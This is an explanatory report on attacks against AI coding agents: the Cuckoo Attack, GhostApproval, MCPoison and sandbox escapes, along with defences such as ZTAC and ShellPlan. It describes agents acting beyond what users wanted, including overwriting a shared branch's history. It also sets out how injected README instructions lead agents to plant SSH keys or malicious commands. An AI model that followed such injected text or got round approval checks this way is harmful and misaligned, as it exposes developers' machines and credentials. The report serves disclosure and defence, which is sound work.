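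| GitHub Copilot in JetBrains | Claude 4 | Yes | 4 | Not available |
| Augment in JetBrains | Claude 4 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | Claude 4 | No | 3 | 0 |
| Trae | Doubao Seed 1.6 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Windsurf | Claude 4 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Lingma | Qwen3 | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Zed | Claude 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The command ran in eight of the nine. In Cursor, the agent could write the altered entry, but the command did not run. The researchers suspect that Cursor filtered out the symbols used to join two commands, but they did not confirm this. They expect the attack would still work in Cursor through other kinds of settings file.

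In six combinations, the agent could make the change with its file-editing tool. In the other three (Cursor, Trae and Lingma), it had to use a terminal command, so a rule that covered only the editing tool would not have stopped the attack.

Users were less likely to catch the attack than the approval counts suggest. Cline prompted the user for up to four approvals, but only one concerned the malicious instruction. Most of the products also did not show the command that started the server.

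Liu and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made with each product, so "yes" means that the attack can work, but not necessarily reliably. They also identified eleven kinds of file that can contain commands, including build scripts and editor tasks, but used only MCP settings when they compared the nine combinations.

### How many developers delegate these edits

The attack depends on people letting agents edit settings, so Liu and colleagues surveyed users of AI code editors. About 80% were very willing to have an agent set up a development environment from a README, or had already done so. The figure was 74% for build configuration and 73% for editor settings. These percentages combine willingness with actual use, so they don't measure how many people have let an agent do these tasks.

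Of the 64 survey participants who used an auto-approve mode, 49 understood the risks, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using it. This suggests that warning current users about the risks would not change their behavior much.

The sample was small and was recruited through professional networks and online forums, so it may not represent developers generally. The paper lists 124 participants in the main text but 112 in the appendix.

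### Changes since the Cuckoo tests

Microsoft and ByteDance, which makes Trae, confirmed the vulnerability to the researchers. MITRE also agreed to put the researchers' proposal for a new category of software weakness through public review. The vendors took the report seriously, but their responses do not show that they fixed the flaw.

Cursor and Zed have changed some related behaviour. Cursor's editor stopped letting the agent create a new MCP settings file without approval in version 1.3.9, shortly before the paper appeared. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 64109*, the test version of Cursor's command-line agent started MCP servers from a cloned project without any warning until Cursor fixed this in the release of 17 September 2025. Zed's trust check, added in December 2025, also applies to a project's MCP servers.

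These changes make it harder for a project or an agent to add a server without the user's knowledge. They help less against the Cuckoo Attack, in which the user wants the server and expects the agent to edit the settings. A user who approves that edit without reading the whole command could still install the attacker's version.

The tests date from mid-2025, and the paper names the models it used but not the product versions, so its results are weak evidence about current releases of products such as Windsurf, Lingma and Augment. Anyone who has let an agent install an MCP server can check for this attack by comparing the start command in their settings with the one in the server's official documentation.

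## What trust and approval prompts tell the user

A user could have caught the Cuckoo Attack by reading the whole start command before approving the edit. But careful reading doesn't help if the prompt shows the wrong file, or if someone changes the command after approval. Researchers have found both faults in popular coding agents, and they disagree with some vendors about who is responsible when a user clicks "yes".

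An approval prompt for an edit covers one change to one file, whereas a trust prompt covers a whole folder. Because the approval prompt is so specific, users have good reason to assume it describes exactly what they are approving.

### GhostApproval

On 8 July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published an attack that used a symbolic link to make coding agents change files outside the workspace. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that the attack worked on all six products tested: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf.

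The attacker publishes a repository containing `project_settings.json`, which looks like an ordinary settings file but is a symbolic link to the list of SSH keys that can log in to the developer's machine. The README's setup instructions include adding a line to this file, and that line is the attacker's key. When the developer asks the agent to set up the project, the agent follows the README and writes to the link, which adds the key to that list.

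The attacker can then log in without a password if the machine runs an SSH service they can reach, The Hacker News notes. Another version of the attack needs no SSH service because its link points to the shell's startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

Attackers have abused symbolic links on Unix systems for decades. According to The Hacker News, the agents request approval for the path they were given, then write with ordinary file operations that follow links. Adversa AI had published nearly the same attack in May 2026 under the name SymJack. It also worked on GitHub Copilot and Grok Build, so the weakness extends beyond the products Wiz tested.

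Wiz gives no success rate for GhostApproval. The attack requires the model to follow the README, which is a fairly easy condition to meet when the user has asked it to. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

### Prompts that named the wrong file

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user before writing, but the prompt named the link instead of the file it led to.

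In Claude Code, the model wrote in its reasoning that `project_settings.json` was "actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a shell). The approval prompt then read, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The harness presumably built that question from the path in the tool call, so the user never saw what the model had worked out.

Wiz attributes the same sentence to Augment. Wiz may have mixed up two transcripts, or both products may have been running the same model. The finding doesn't depend on that sentence, because Wiz also quotes Claude Code recognising a link to its own settings file before showing the same prompt.

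Two accounts of the flaw in Cursor differ on whether the user approved the write. In Wiz's test, Cursor displayed the proposed change under the link's name and wrote to the real target after the user clicked "Accept". According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor checked where a path really led, but if the check failed, it fell back to the original path and wrote there without asking.

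According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549*, an attacker could make the check fail by linking to a file that did not exist yet. The agent could then overwrite the helper program that runs Cursor's sandbox, so that later commands ran outside the sandbox. The two accounts may describe separate discoveries, since The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato AI Labs. In either case, Cursor should have refused to write when it couldn't determine the destination.

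### Tools that wrote before asking

Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before involving the user. Amazon Q then offered an "Undo" button. Windsurf showed "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, which look just like those in a product that waits for approval before changing a file. Rejecting the change may come too late, because an attacker could already have used the new key to log in.

Augment showed no prompt of any kind, and it also read files through links. Wiz linked a project file to fake cloud credentials outside the workspace and asked the agent whether the project contained any keys. Augment displayed the fake key in the chat. A real key displayed this way would be shown only to its owner, but it would also be in the model's context, and an injected instruction could try to send it elsewhere.

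A more accurate prompt would not have fixed these three products, because the user had no chance to refuse before the write.

Writing an edit to disk before the user approves it is defensible for ordinary files, since a developer can usually recover the old version from Git. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in auto mode, where edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. This reasoning fails when a symbolic link points to a file outside the project, because the change doesn't appear in Git's list of changes. A product that applies looser checks to project edits therefore has to confirm that the file is actually in the project.

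The table gives each product's behaviour in Wiz's tests and its status.

| Product | What the user saw | Version Wiz names | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | "Undo" button after the write | Language server before 1.69.0 | Fixed in 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | Prompt naming the link | Before 3.0 | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Antigravity | Prompt naming the link | 1.19.6 | Fixed on 22 May 2026; CVE pending in July |
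| Claude Code | Prompt naming the link | 2.1.42 | Report rejected; versions from 2.1.173 warn the user |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" after the write | 1.9566 | Acknowledged; no fix announced |
| Augment | Nothing | 0.754.3 | Acknowledged; no fix announced |

Amazon fixed the flaw in the language server, a background program that its editor plugins share. The server normally updates itself, and reloading the editor triggers the update. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10.

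Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June 2026, the day Cursor published the CVE. But Mindgard tested Cursor 3.2.16 in April, so version 3.0, which contains the fix, must have been out by then. Many users were probably protected before they could have known about the flaw.

Users of Augment and Windsurf are worse off because neither tool's maker seems to have announced a fix. Augment acknowledged the reports in February. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, received its report on 2 March and acknowledged it on 23 June. Wiz lists both fixes as "in progress" but heard nothing more from either company, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* also reports. The Hacker News advises against using either tool on untrusted repositories. Anyone who has already done so can check whether their SSH login file or shell startup file changed while the agent was running.

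### MCPoison

In GhostApproval, the name in the prompt referred to a different file from the one the user had in mind. In MCPoison, an earlier flaw in Cursor, the name referred to the right thing when the user approved it but to something else later.

Cursor asked the user to approve each MCP server in a project's settings the first time it encountered one. As Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed, Cursor then remembered only the server's name. The attack took three steps:

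1. The attacker adds an MCP server to a shared repository, with a harmless start command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the prompt and approves the server.
3. The attacker keeps the server's name but replaces its command with a malicious one.

After the colleague fetched the change, Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again each time they opened the project. The original prompt may have been accurate, and even a careful user would have approved it.

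According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker needed permission to change a branch the victim was using, or some way to edit files on the victim's machine. This rules out most strangers, but not a malicious colleague or someone who has stolen a colleague's account, and a victim has little reason to suspect either.

The flaw affects Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier. Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now prompts the user for approval again after any change to a server's entry, even an added space. Cursor did not mention the vulnerability in its release notes, so Charikov and colleagues had to confirm the fix by testing it. Codex had the same flaw until version 0.23.0.

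### What an approval is attached to

In both GhostApproval and MCPoison, the product tied the user's approval to a name and then acted on whatever that name pointed to. In GhostApproval, the attacker used a symbolic link to choose the target before the user answered the prompt. In MCPoison, the attacker changed what the name pointed to once the user had approved it.

Cursor's fix ties the approval to the full text of the server's entry, which is much better, but that text can refer to code stored elsewhere. In Check Point's demonstration, the malicious entry started a script in a separate file. If a user approved an entry that pointed to a harmless script, an attacker could presumably change the script later without changing the entry. Based on Check Point's description of the fix, Cursor would not ask for approval again. An entry that names a software package without a version has the same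 gap.

Antunovic reports in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a user's trust in a folder carries over to every later session. All three vendors closed a report about this in February 2026 without fixing it.

Vendors have a practical reason not to repeat the trust prompt whenever a project's files change. The files change almost every time a developer fetches updates, and few people would keep reading a prompt that appeared that often. A reasonable compromise is to ask again only when a file that can start programs has changed, as Cursor now does for MCP servers.

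### How often users say yes

Extra prompts are useful only if people read them. According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August.

Users approve some requests less readily than others. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People evidently do read a question when the answer affects their work. But many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different approach, so they don't show that people are good at noticing danger.

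People seem to become less careful as they see more prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unnecessary prompts may therefore make people less likely to refuse a dangerous command later. The dangerous commands were visible, unlike the targets in GhostApproval, so correcting what a prompt displays will not by itself make people refuse.

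Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts or none. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but fully accepts that people tire of confirming actions. Anthropic's figures don't cover the folder trust prompt, and there seems to be no published acceptance rate for it.

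### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report in February 2026 as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. In Anthropic's view, the user had made the decision twice, first by confirming that they trusted the folder and then by approving the edit.

Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a project file but the agent is about to change the user's SSH login file, a user who approves it has not agreed to that change.

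Anthropic's position has some merit. No agent can be safe in every folder, so somebody has to decide which projects to trust. A user could also have found the link beforehand, since a detailed file listing shows where each link points. But people ask an agent to set up a project largely so they don't have to inspect it themselves.

A developer can have good reason to trust a project and still end up running malicious code. The Hacker News describes a worm called Miasma that planted agent settings files in one of Microsoft's Azure repositories in 2026. Few developers would have hesitated to trust a project from Microsoft, but opening this one in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini ran the malicious program. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories.

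Anthropic's argument is weaker where it relies on the edit prompt. If trusting the folder had been enough, Claude Code would not have needed to ask for approval of the edit. The prompt gave the user reason to think their answer still mattered, but it omitted the fact they most needed.

On 7 July 2026, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, and its test showed no warning. The warning may have missed this case, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong version. Anthropic now agrees that users should see such a warning, and disputes only that leaving it out was a vulnerability.

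Anthropic's rule does not exclude every flaw involving symbolic links. An advisory for Claude Code, reposted as Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, classes one such flaw as a sandbox escape. A command in the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the workspace, and Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, would then follow the link and write to its target. The difference seems to be that a sandbox is supposed to work regardless of what the user has trusted.

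According to Wiz's own table, three of the six vendors had treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it. Wiz calls this a majority when defending its position, but it is half. Wiz also sells a product that detects this attack.

Another flaw in Amazon Q supports Wiz's side better. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that before version 1.65.0 of the language server, commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically, but only if the user had trusted the workspace. Under Anthropic's reasoning, that trust might have been enough to dismiss the report, but AWS issued a CVE and fixed the flaw.

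### Forever Security and the cost of saying no

The same argument came up again in October 2026, when the company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five coding products. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports, citing the trust prompt. A flaw in Codex and VS Code that could expose files outside the project still had no fix on 29 October.

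Gal Weizman of Forever replied that "not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable", so everyone accepts. If he is right, the prompt gives users no real choice, and a vendor can't rely on their answer.

That fairly describes Cursor's editor and Snowflake's CoCo Desktop, but not all coding tools, since IBM's Bob still works in an untrusted folder. Weizman also gives no figures for how many people accept the trust prompt. Still, if a product does little without trust, its vendor has a weak case for treating a "yes" as a considered decision.

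Anthropic declined Forever's 23 July report on the browser flaws but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. The reports may have differed in some important way, but if they didn't, the trust prompt is a poor test of which reported flaws deserve a fix.

### Which cases each argument explains

Anthropic's argument is strongest when a user of a current version of Claude Code sees a warning that a link leads to their shell's startup file and accepts anyway. It is also fairly strong for hooks that start after the user trusts a folder, now that the trust prompt describes the risk more clearly.

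The argument that the user gave approval does not explain the Windsurf, Amazon Q and Augment cases, where nobody approved the edit before it happened. It also does not cover flaws that take effect before the trust prompt appears, and Anthropic itself has fixed flaws of this kind. OpenAI's reply to Cymulate had a similar weakness because it relied on an approval that Codex had not asked for.

Wiz's argument explains the prompts that named the wrong file, but it needs some adjustment for MCPoison, where the prompt was accurate when the user read it and became false later. In both cases, an approval should apply only to the exact file or command that the user saw.

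Neither argument covers the testers who approved a dangerous command that was displayed correctly. Anthropic could say that they were responsible for their answers, but it responded to the experiment by relying less on people's answers. In February it had cited a user's approval as a reason to reject a report, and by August it was publishing evidence that approval prompts seldom stop anything. The two positions are compatible, because a person can be responsible for a decision and still make it badly. But a vendor that knows how rarely users refuse should not treat their approval as much of a safeguard.

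A classifier that approves actions on the user's behalf can also misjudge what the user agreed to. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic said at the time of the tests, in March 2026, that it had found no fix for this mistake whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It has since strengthened the classifier.

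## Defences and how well they performed

In GhostApproval and MCPoison, a user approved a name, but the product acted on something else that the name referred to. Commey argues that many attacks on coding agents have this cause, and built a prototype called ZTAC (Zero-Trust Agent Cells) to test a remedy. Li's prototype, ShellPlan, handles only shell commands. Neither is a finished product, so for now developers depend on the settings of existing tools and on isolating the agent.

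### Names and objects

Commey calls whatever a name refers to its object. A check can approve a name while an unexpected object takes effect, and Commey finds this gap in five places:

| What the check approves | What takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A path | The file that the operating system opens | A link to the user's SSH login file (GhostApproval) |
| A program and its arguments | What the program does with those arguments | `git show` writing a file (GitPwned) |
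| A Git command | Programs named in the repository's settings | A helper program (GitSpawn) |
| A write inside the workspace | The program that another tool later runs | A replaced Python interpreter in Cursor |
| A request that the user has read | The request that runs afterwards | A changed MCP server (MCPoison) |

MCPoison is not one of Commey's examples, but it fits the description.

Coding agents make this old problem worse because a hijacked agent can create the misleading name itself, for instance by making a symbolic link and then asking to read it.

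The account does not explain the failures of default settings. Cursor ran a project's tasks because Workspace Trust was off, so there was no check that could have given a wrong result. Modes that approve every command also lack such a check. Antigravity's allow-by-default sandbox had rules, but none for the features that Lisichkin used. The account fits the Docker problem only loosely, because the agent connected to the program that the sandbox allowed it to reach.

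Commey also does not explain why a model follows instructions in a README, but assumes that the attacker already controls the agent. Commey leaves out repository files that the developer's other tools would run anyway.

### How ZTAC handles a request

ZTAC runs the whole agent, not just its commands, in a sandbox called a cell. The agent can load its own program and send requests to a broker, a separate program outside the cell. It cannot open project files, use the network or start other programs by itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this principle complete mediation: every request must pass a check that the agent cannot bypass.

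Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is really a symbolic link to `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords.

1. The broker verifies the request's digital signature and rejects copies of earlier requests.
2. It follows the link, finds that the request would read `.env`, and records the number that identifies this file on the disk.
3. It looks up `.env` in its policy, which can allow a request, refuse it or require approval. The default rules require approval for files that probably contain credentials.
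4. It holds the request and shows the reviewer "read .env", even though the agent asked for `config.txt`.
5. If the reviewer approves, the agent sends the request again. The broker follows the path afresh, and the approval is void if the link now leads elsewhere. An approval works once and expires after ten minutes.
6. The broker opens the file one folder at a time, refusing to follow any link that has appeared since, and confirms that it has reached the file it identified earlier.

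To run a program, the agent names the program and its arguments separately, so there is no shell command string to misread. The broker refuses dangerous Git options, including abbreviated ones, and overrides the Git settings that could start a hook or helper program.

Each program then runs in its own sandbox, which the broker generates from the same policy, so a Python script can't read `.env` either. If an action would need approval when requested directly, the sandbox blocks programs from taking it, because a running program has no way to request approval.

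### ZTAC against 74 attacks

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several setups. With no protection, all 74 succeeded. An allowlist let 66 succeed, and adding a sandbox for commands reduced that to 56. Against ZTAC, 2 succeeded, and the broker held another 14 for a reviewer.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held by ZTAC |
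|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handing a file to another tool | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows favour ZTAC because they test protections that the simpler setups lack. The attacks that bypass the broker also assume that the attacker has taken over the agent's program, which prompt injection does not normally allow. Without those 21 attacks, the allowlist failed to stop 45 of the remaining 53, the allowlist with a sandbox failed to stop 35, and ZTAC failed to stop only 2.

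Commey modelled the command sandbox on commercial ones but gave it no rules for particular files in the workspace. Codex and Claude Code do protect some workspace files, so the figure of 56 probably makes them look weaker than they are.

All eight attacks that handed a file to another tool succeeded against both simpler setups. ZTAC blocked the three in which a Python script planted the file and held the five in which the agent asked to write it directly. Commey then acted as the developer and ran the planted repositories and the planted interpreter outside any sandbox. For editor tasks and hooks, Commey checked only whether the file was in place.

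Ten of the 74 attacks reproduce published incidents, including GitPwned and GhostApproval. The allowlist alone stopped none of these ten, and the allowlist with a sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three. Commey reproduced how each incident worked but did not run the affected products.

ZTAC's result depends heavily on the reviewer. When Commey removed the approval step, so that sensitive requests ran immediately, 18 more attacks succeeded, while removing any other single defence let through at most seven. The 18 included 13 of the 14 attacks that ZTAC had held for approval, so a reviewer who approved everything would have let about 15 attacks succeed instead of 2. Commey did not test human reviewers. ZTAC's prompts at least name the right file, but in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved dangerous commands that the prompt had displayed correctly.

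The two attacks that succeeded sent a secret key to an address the policy allowed. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but one attack encoded the key and the other sent it in two halves. Better scanning won't fix this, since there are endless ways to disguise a key. Commey suggests either tracking where sensitive data goes or making sure that no agent has both access to secrets and a way to send them out.

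### What ZTAC costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and asked for approval 8 times. It failed when a program had to start another program, when the agent created a Python virtual environment and when a script read the project's `.env` file. It completed four of seven longer workflows. The simpler setups completed everything.

ZTAC's most serious drawback is that it bans programs from starting other programs. Build tools do this constantly, and `npm test` starts a shell to run the project's script, so ZTAC presumably could not run a JavaScript project's tests. Commey imposed the ban partly to prevent a process from continuing to run and swapping files while the broker handled a later request. Linux can end all of a program's descendants together, which might allow a looser rule, but Commey has built ZTAC only for macOS.

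The delay is trivial by comparison, and nobody would notice it while waiting for a language model to reply. An empty request takes 4 milliseconds, and the programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC.

### Flaws in ZTAC itself

While building and testing ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent then pointed the link at `.env` and used the same approval. In another, the reviewer approved a commit that corrected a typo, and the agent added a backdoor to the commit before making it. A third flaw let a carefully chosen file name become part of the sandbox's rules and widen what they allowed.

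Commey fixed all eight flaws before the evaluation. But Commey had designed the whole system to prevent this mistake and still made it seven times, so ordinary vendors are unlikely to avoid it just by being careful. More such flaws probably remain, since Commey reports that adding attacks to the test suite kept uncovering new ones.

The tests were also fairly narrow. Commey used one small Python project and scripted requests, without connecting ZTAC to a real coding agent.

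### How ShellPlan runs a command

An ordinary approval check reads a command *s* and, if it approves, passes *s* to a shell that reads it again. Li removes the second reading. ShellPlan turns *s* into a plan *P*, checks *P* and then runs *P* itself. A plan consists of simple commands of the form

*c* = ⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, *R*⟩,

joined by the usual shell operators. Here *A* is any variables set in front of the command, *w*₀ is the program, the other words are its arguments, and *R* lists files to read from or write to. If the text uses shell syntax that ShellPlan does not support, there is no plan and the command needs approval.

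Before running a plan, ShellPlan compares each command with a description of what its program may do. Li wrote descriptions for 20 common programs, listing the options and number of file names each may take. For example, `uniq` may take one file name, so ShellPlan does not approve a `uniq` command that names a second file to write to. ShellPlan repeats this check after replacing variables with their values. Before starting Git, it inspects the repository's settings and proceeds only if all of them are on a list of harmless settings.

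ShellPlan never switches off the operating system's sandbox, which was the fault Li found in Codex's allow rules.

Li proves that no part of *s* ever reaches a shell. Li also proves limits on which files an approved plan can write and which programs it can start, but this second proof holds only if the 20 programs behave as Li describes. To test those descriptions, Li checked whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value, the detail that was wrong in Anthropic's pattern for `xargs`. The final version had no mismatches, though an earlier one had nine.

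ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 attack commands from Li's study of existing products. This is not surprising, because Li designed it after studying how those attacks worked. It also approved none of 207 further attacks that Li generated with several models, which is somewhat better evidence. ShellPlan would have interrupted users for 12 of 161 harmless commands (7%), less than half as many as Mistral Vibe or Codex.

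Like Commey, Li found many mistakes. Two audits of earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and an audit of the final version found one more, in how ShellPlan recognises a Git folder.

### A fixed check compared with a model as judge

Li also compared ShellPlan with a language model that judges each command. Ten models served as the agent, and each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones under four conditions: no check, Roo Code's check, a judge based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ShellPlan. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any that needed approval failed and the agent had to find another way.

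Four of the harmless tasks were designed to use shell features that ShellPlan does not support. The table lists these separately from the standard development tasks. The delay is the median time that checking added to a task in which the agent used the shell.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Added delay |
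|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's check | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model as judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6.06 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Roo Code's check had the worst trade-off, since it stopped few attacks and still made nine tasks fail. The choice between the judge and ShellPlan is closer. If the two were equally good at stopping attacks, a gap as large as 6 to 0 would occur about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the 90 attempts as independent, but they are nine tasks repeated with ten models, so it overstates the evidence for a difference.

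Agents completed 13 more harmless tasks with the judge than with ShellPlan, and tasks written to use syntax that ShellPlan does not support accounted for 12 of that difference. Results on standard tasks were almost equal. How much ShellPlan interferes with harmless work therefore depends on how often agents use such syntax. It also depends on how capable the agent's model is. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed all 36 of their standard tasks and 56 of 60 harmless tasks overall, often by rewriting a command that ShellPlan had stopped. The four smaller models completed only 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33 with no check.

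The judge's six-second delay, which Li emphasises, is tolerable in a task that takes several minutes. A stronger argument for ShellPlan is that an attacker can't use persuasive text to get a command approved. The judge, however, can assess commands that nobody has written a description for. A vendor could sensibly use both, with fixed rules for familiar commands and a model for the rest. Li did not test that combination or the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, which may perform better or worse than this judge.

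### How much real work ShellPlan covers

Li also replayed 60 recorded sessions of agents fixing bugs in real projects. In 48 of them, ShellPlan approved 343 of 456 read-only steps (75%), slightly more than Codex's check did. In the other 12, which came from an agent called OpenHands, it approved none of the 108 read-only steps. OpenHands began every command with `cd`, which changes the current folder, and ShellPlan does not support `cd`. Li could probably add support for it, but without it ShellPlan is nearly useless with OpenHands.

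A project's tests are harder to run safely. When Li allowed the Python test runner `pytest`, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan approved had effects outside the read-only policy, all caused by `pytest`. Test runners execute whatever code the project contains, so Li's proof about files and programs does not cover them, and a sandbox is still needed to limit the damage.

ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks that had succeeded without it in an unmodified copy of Codex 0.171.0. However, Li had to turn off Codex's own shell tool, and ShellPlan ran its commands outside Codex's sandbox. During startup, before the first model turn, Codex also ran a program named in the repository's Git settings, which a check on the model's commands cannot stop. Li reported the flaw to OpenAI and is withholding the details until it is fixed.

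Commey and Li both tested their own systems and published the results as preprints. Independent researchers should try to break ZTAC and ShellPlan before anyone treats 2 of 74 or 0 of 90 as a reliable estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also points out that an agent's permissions should depend on its task, but that nobody yet has a reliable way to turn an ordinary request into precise rules, a problem neither prototype solves.

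### Read-only settings folders

Developers can already use the simplest defence, which is to prevent the agent from changing its own settings. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend making the agent's settings folder read-only inside the sandbox, even if the settings file doesn't exist yet. Current versions of Codex and Claude Code protect their main settings files, and developers who run an agent in a container can mount the folder as read-only.

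This stops an injected instruction from adding a hook or loosening the next session's sandbox. It does not protect against dangerous settings that came with the repository, or cover files that belong to other programs, such as a Python interpreter. Cohen and colleagues want products to require approval whenever an agent creates or changes anything that a host program runs automatically. They also suggest buyers ask vendors whether the product can distinguish files the agent wrote from files the user wrote.

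According to Anthropic, the Claude Code mode that skips permission checks also skips the prompts for writing to the `.git` and `.claude` folders, so developers should use it only in a container or virtual machine.

### A container or virtual machine without credentials

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, separates how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do. Better models have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine limits the damage, whatever caused the failure.

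This is the most useful measure for an individual developer. Unlike Claude Code's built-in sandbox, it also encloses hooks, MCP servers and file tools. It would have contained most of the attacks that ran a program from the agent's own process, including hooks at startup, GitSpawn and commands that slipped past an approval check. It works even if the user approves every request.

How well a sandbox protects credentials depends largely on what the developer puts inside it. Willison (2026), in a blog post named after Anthropic's article *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes the article's point that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot be stolen from it. SSH keys, cloud tokens and publishing rights should therefore stay out. So should Docker's socket, which would give the agent a way back to the host, and the user's own settings folder, which Gemini CLI shared with its container.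 The agent still needs to log in to its model. Commey's solution is for a program outside the sandbox to add the key to each request. A developer without such a program can at least use a key with a low spending limit.

A container does not stop programs outside it from running files the agent has written. If the agent works in a folder shared with the host, and the developer opens that folder in an editor on the host, the editor can run whatever the agent planted there. Running the editor's own tools in the container avoids this. Another option is to keep a separate copy of the project in the container and bring changes out as Git commits. Commits do not carry the repository's own Git settings, but they can include an editor task, so the developer needs to read the changes before opening them.

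The agent can also still damage the project itself or send out its source code, unless something limits the network.

### Deny-by-default rules

Several permissive defaults are easy to change. For example, Cursor users can turn on Workspace Trust to block automatic tasks, but this doesn't protect them in folders they have trusted.

Claude Code can run commands unsandboxed even when its sandbox is turned on. According to an October 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation, this happens if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

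If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally gets a prompt first, but an existing allow rule for that command approves the retry without one. This resembles the Codex problem but is narrower, because the command must first fail in the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns the retry off, though before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could turn it back on.

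Developers should also block access to credentials through both Claude Code's file tools and its shell commands. According to a University of Vermont guide, the two reach the same files by different routes, and a rule for one doesn't automatically cover the other. For example, a sandbox rule against reading a key does not stop Claude Code's Read tool, which needs a separate permission rule.

Network rules work best as a short list of permitted addresses. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's documentation, turning on network access in Codex without the network proxy gives commands unrestricted access. With the proxy on, they can reach only what the network policy allows. Limiting access this way makes it much harder to send stolen data to an attacker's server, but an attacker may still be able to use a permitted address, as in the two attacks that beat ZTAC.

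These rules limit what a command can do inside the sandbox, but they don't restrict programs that start outside it, such as a project's hooks.

### Managed settings

A company can enforce many of these choices through managed settings, which an administrator controls. Tired users can't switch these protections off, and settings in a cloned project can't loosen them.

In Claude Code, a repository's settings can normally exempt particular commands from the sandbox. If an administrator uses managed settings to stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox, it also ignores any repository setting that loosens the sandbox. An individual can get the same protection by passing that setting on the command line when starting Claude Code. Administrators can also disable the mode that skips permission checks.

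OpenAI's *Permissions* says that an administrator can list the permission profiles that employees may use in Codex. Codex then blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement within the company, where employees must use either the read-only or the workspace-write sandbox and a managed policy limits network access.

A matching allow rule can still remove the sandbox in Codex 0.171.0, so administrators should also check which allow rules their developers have saved.

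Administrators can also turn off Claude Code's auto mode, but that is not obviously safer, because each decision then returns to a developer who may be tired of prompts. A company that turns it off should also require the sandbox.
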